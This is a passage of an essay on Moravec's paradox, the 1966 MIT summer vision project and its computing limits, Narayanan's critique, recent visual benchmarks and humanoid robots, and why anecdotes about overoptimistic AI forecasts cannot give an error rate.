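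The mathematician I. J. Good came close to doing this in 1962, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Good pointed out that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only a million of them in human form. He suggested that the main problem might therefore be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which cannot play draughts. A machine baby would cost many times more than the lizard, but a machine baby Newton would cost only slightly more than an ordinary machine baby. Hans Moravec made a very similar argument famous in 1988. Good guessed that such machines would transform science in 1978.

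### Why seeing feels easy

Moravec, a robotics researcher, set out the paradox in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's skills in perception and mobility was "difficult or impossible". He thought that evolution had spent about a billion years refining the parts of the brain that sense and move, while abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people had not yet become good at it. On this account, mathematics feels harder than seeing because people are much worse at it, and how hard a task feels doesn't show how much computation it needs. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes Moravec's explanation at length, then argues against it, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology.

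Minsky gave a related reason in *The Society of Mind* (1986): "In general, we're least aware of what our minds do best." Someone looking at a cigarette pack does not notice distinguishing the lettering from the edges of the box, so a programmer could not tell from the experience of seeing that this step exists.

The 1966 project fits this account only in part. Papert broke the recognition of a cylinder into steps that people take without noticing, and he began with scenes that avoided many of the difficulties. The general point was also already known. At a panel discussion with Minsky in 1961, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, contrasted long numerical calculations, which were easy for computers, with pattern recognition and judgment, which were "unusually difficult and cumbersome". The group seems to have misjudged how much of the difficulty would remain after Papert had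 simplified the scenes.

### How far short the PDP-6 fell

Moravec's second argument was about computing power. In the early 1970s he worked on simple stereoscopic vision with a PDP-10, the successor to the PDP-6 that Papert's group used. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that the computer was far too slow to do even that in real time. Many of his colleagues disagreed with his argument. His adviser, John McCarthy, held that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. In 1961 Minsky had doubted that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person "in fairly broad areas", but he thought it was possible.

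For his book, Moravec started from the retina because its function is comparatively well understood. He compared its detection of edges and motion with the computer-vision steps that do roughly the same job. This comparison gave an estimate of a billion operations per second, or 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). Zadrozny's 1996 conference paper *Natural Language Processing* lists Moravec's estimates for several other tasks, including 1,000,000 MIPS for the whole human visual system.

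*The Evolution of the DECsystem 10* (Bell, Kotok and colleagues, 1978), a history by the PDP-6's designers, gives the machine's average speed as 0.25 MIPS. Dividing Moravec's figures by 0.25 gives the number of PDP-6s each task would need, which is also the number of seconds one PDP-6 would take to do one second's work.

| Task | Moravec's estimate (MIPS) | PDP-6s needed | Time for one PDP-6 to do one second's work |
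|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking a white line in perfect light | 1 | 4 | 4 seconds |
| Simple road navigation | 10 | 40 | 40 seconds |
| Human retina | 1,000 | 4,000 | 67 minutes |
| Grandmaster chess | 10,000 | 40,000 | 11 hours |
| Monkey visual system | 100,000 | 400,000 | 4.6 days |
| Human visual system | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 46 days |

If the group had run its PDP-6 nonstop from July 7 to the end of August, the machine would have done as much computing as human vision does in a little over one second. The table also gives a measure of the paradox, since by its figures seeing takes a hundred times as much computing as grandmaster chess.

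These estimates are rough, however. Moravec's figure for the whole brain went from 1 trillion operations per second in 1974 to 10 trillion in the 1980s and 100 trillion in the 1990s. The last increase came mostly from scaling up from the retina by brain volume instead of by number of neurons. If vision kept the same share of the total, it would need 40 million PDP-6s. The chess figure looks low too. Moravec later estimated that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, worked at the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS.

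More importantly, Papert's goal was much narrower than human vision. His programs had to interpret one still picture of a few plain solids, and they could run slowly. A picture of 256 by 256 points has 65,536 readings. At 100 instructions per reading, a PDP-6 could process them all in about 26 seconds. Memory was a tighter limit. At one reading per word, the picture needed four times the group's 16,000-word memory, though a much larger memory was due that summer. The group's block-stacking system worked in the spring of 1968, when the PDP-6's newest successor still averaged only 0.38 MIPS. A shortage of computing power therefore helps explain why general vision took decades, but it does little to explain why the project missed its July goal.

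### Narayanan's objections

Narayanan's first complaint is that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would need a sample of tasks and a measure of how hard each is for people and for AI. Researchers who say the paradox holds are thinking of the tasks that people in their field find interesting. They leave out the thousands that are easy for both people and AI, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing tic-tac-toe, and those that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts.

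Omitting tasks that are easy for both people and computers, or hard for both, can create a pattern where none exists. In a hypothetical set of 400 tasks, 100 are easy for both, 100 are hard for both, 100 are easy only for people and 100 are easy only for computers. Half the tasks that are easy for people are easy for computers, and so are half the tasks that are hard for people, so difficulty for people doesn't predict difficulty for computers. But leaving out the first two groups means that every remaining task that is easy for people is hard for computers, and Moravec's paradox appears to hold without exception.

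This is a strong objection to the slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI, and vice versa. It is a weaker objection to what Moravec wrote in 1988, because he compared particular skills, and his comparison could be right even if there were no general pattern. The narrower claim is also enough for discussing the summer project, since tic-tac-toe has no bearing on whether seeing was harder than it felt.

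Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Reasoning may be recent, but it builds on what animal brains could already do, and there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning for a computer to acquire. The early reasoning programs that Moravec praised worked in closed domains, where someone had specified all the rules, but failed on open-ended problems that required common sense.

The division between closed and open domains fits the MIT group's experience better than the division between reasoning and perception, because some vision problems were much easier for the group than others. Guzman's SEE could separate overlapping solids in a clean line drawing, where someone had already decided what counted as a line or a corner. Three real white cubes under a lamp gave the group much more trouble, because nobody had made those decisions.

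Finally, Narayanan points out that computer vision used to be a standard example of the paradox. He says people stopped citing it after around 2012 and 2013, when deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on examples) suddenly made computers much better at tasks such as object recognition. He adds that researchers had worked out most of the ideas by the 1980s, and that the delay was largely because no one had yet used graphics processors for AI. This history counts against using the paradox to predict what will stay hard, but it supports Moravec's other argument, that the computers of the time were far too weak.

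### Robots and simple visual puzzles in 2026

Vision still comes up in the discussion. In the same month as Narayanan's essay, *KidVis* (2026) reported a large gap between people and AI models on ten kinds of child-level visual task, and presented it as confirmation of Moravec's paradox. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on 388 questions that need little language or outside knowledge. Adults got 94.1 percent right, while the best model, a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, got 49.7 percent. In a pilot study, it was about 20 percent behind six-year-olds. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 92.8 percent on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images.

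On puzzles that involve following a line through a tangle, people scored 89.5 percent, Gemini 13.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 31.6. Tracing an outline was one of the simpler parts of Papert's plan. He left naming objects such as cups and tools until last, but deep learning has made that kind of task routine. The order of difficulty depends on the method as well as the task, so it is hard to infer from human experience.

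The puzzles cannot confirm the paradox as a general rule. Both teams chose tasks that people find easy, so the results can show that some of these tasks are hard for AI, but not how common such tasks are. Part of the gap may come from requiring the models to answer in words. When Chen and colleagues had image and video generators draw their answers instead, they saw promising gains on line-following, although the results were still unreliable.

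The scores are also already old, since they are for models from late 2025 and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2 with much stronger systems. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of one of them, reports a score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. Astra beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96 percent of the levels. These puzzles test spatial reasoning more than the ability to read a cluttered picture, so the result does not settle whether Astra can follow a tangled line. But it would be a mistake to quote the January scores as the state of machine vision at the end of the year.

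Robots are better evidence for Moravec's paradox. For Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (March 2026), a reporter asked two leading roboticists whether their best-known humanoids could handle any set of stairs or any doorway. "Not reliably," said Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics. Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, did not think the problem was "totally solved". Both had watched humanoids fall over constantly at a 2015 competition. The machines had improved enormously since then, partly because deep learning had given them better vision.

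Much of the remaining difficulty is in controlling force. A person opening a bottle feels the cap resist, but the newest robot models mostly learn to move from one position to another, and videos of people doing chores do not record how hard they push. A robot can compensate by moving slowly, which is why Boston Dynamics' Atlas handles car parts very slowly even though it dances fluidly. The MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake pointed out that existing hardware is very capable when a person operates it remotely. This suggests that robots lack the unconscious sensorimotor knowledge that Moravec described. Self-driving cars are an important exception, since they perceive and move through open streets, and Narayanan describes them as much safer than human drivers.

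Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. AI could therefore solve very difficult mathematics problems before humanoid robots could be trusted to open every door. Moravec would have expected that order, but Narayanan might have too, since he suggests that AI improves fastest where a computer can check huge numbers of attempts. A computer can check a proof much more easily than it can simulate the feel of a sticking door.

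### Early optimism and the *Life* quotation

Whether AI forecasts tend to be too optimistic is a separate question, and a schedule for one summer's programming is odd evidence to use in answering it. Muehlhauser checked the original sources for many published forecasts of human-level AI and concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. Memo 100, from 1966, falls well inside that period.

Some of the optimism was real. In 1967 Minsky wrote that "within a generation" few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, it ended between 1992 and 1997, and neither prediction had come true by then. Because Minsky published this himself, it is much better evidence of overconfidence than anything in the popular story.

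Other famous examples are weaker. In 1960 Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do", a line often quoted as a prediction of human-level AI. In the same passage he expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as those that require flexible handling of rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. His forecast was still too bold, but he had noticed that physical work in messy places would be among the last worth automating.

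The best-known quotation comes from a 1970 *Life* article by Brad Darrach, in which Minsky promises "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach was certainly careless. He misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot he was writing about, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that Shakey could travel about the moon for months at a time, although by another account it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said the article described demonstrations that never took place.

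None of this proves that Minsky was cautious in 1970. He later recalled agreeing with McCarthy that an intelligent machine might take four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing that range is from 1981. Like the popular story, the quotation is doubtful but easy to believe because Minsky had a reputation for optimism.

A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field is more useful than any single quotation. Of those who answered, 27 percent expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32 percent expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent thought it would take more than 50 (the total is 101 because of rounding). The first group's forecast had proved wrong by 1992 and the second's by 2022. Most respondents were therefore too optimistic, but the largest group was not, and only about a quarter expected human-level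 AI as soon as people now say the whole field did.

### Why one failure cannot give an error rate

Estimating how often AI forecasts are too optimistic requires a list of forecasts that includes the successes and the ones that proved too cautious. The popular story supplies one forecast. Even if someone had picked Memo 100 at random, it would be weak evidence. If every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent seemed equally likely beforehand, then after one failure there is a 95 percent chance that the true rate lies between 16 and 99 percent.

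People remember the story because the plan failed and its supposed authors were famous, so it is not a randomly chosen example. Suppose 50 out of 100 forecasts were too optimistic and 50 were too cautious. If people still retell ten of the optimistic ones and one of the cautious ones, about 91 percent of the surviving anecdotes are about overoptimism, even though the errors were evenly balanced.

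The written record has similar gaps. Most early AI publications contain no forecast of human-level AI, and Muehlhauser suspects that sceptics had less reason to write one down. He found that 46 of the 65 published forecasts in one collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists from the 1990s, and the subjects of one interview series in 2011 and 2012. He therefore declined to draw strong conclusions from patterns in the collection.

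### Forecasts that were too cautious

Forecasts that were too pessimistic are also easy to find. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translation requires intuition, which computers cannot have, yet computers now translate routinely. Two years later Shannon warned that prophecies about technology are usually "far too conservative", because people extrapolate in a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially.

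The clearest recent case of forecasters underestimating AI comes from mathematics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for people with strong forecasting records and subject specialists. On average, the forecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

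Narayanan's essay may be another example. In January 2026 he described AI that could replace human expertise in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research as "still very much unsolved". Later that year, OpenAI announced Astra's FrontierMath score and reported that the model had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. This doesn't affect his point about law, and he had allowed that a breakthrough could come at any time. But his description was out of date within months for at least mathematical research.

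These cases do not give an error rate either, since they were also chosen because the forecast missed. Events with a 2.3 percent chance still happen about one time in 43. A tournament at least records its forecasts in advance and scores the successes along with the failures. Even so, a run of misses on AI questions between 2022 and 2025 could be one surprise counted several times, if it reflects only that progress was faster than almost anyone expected.
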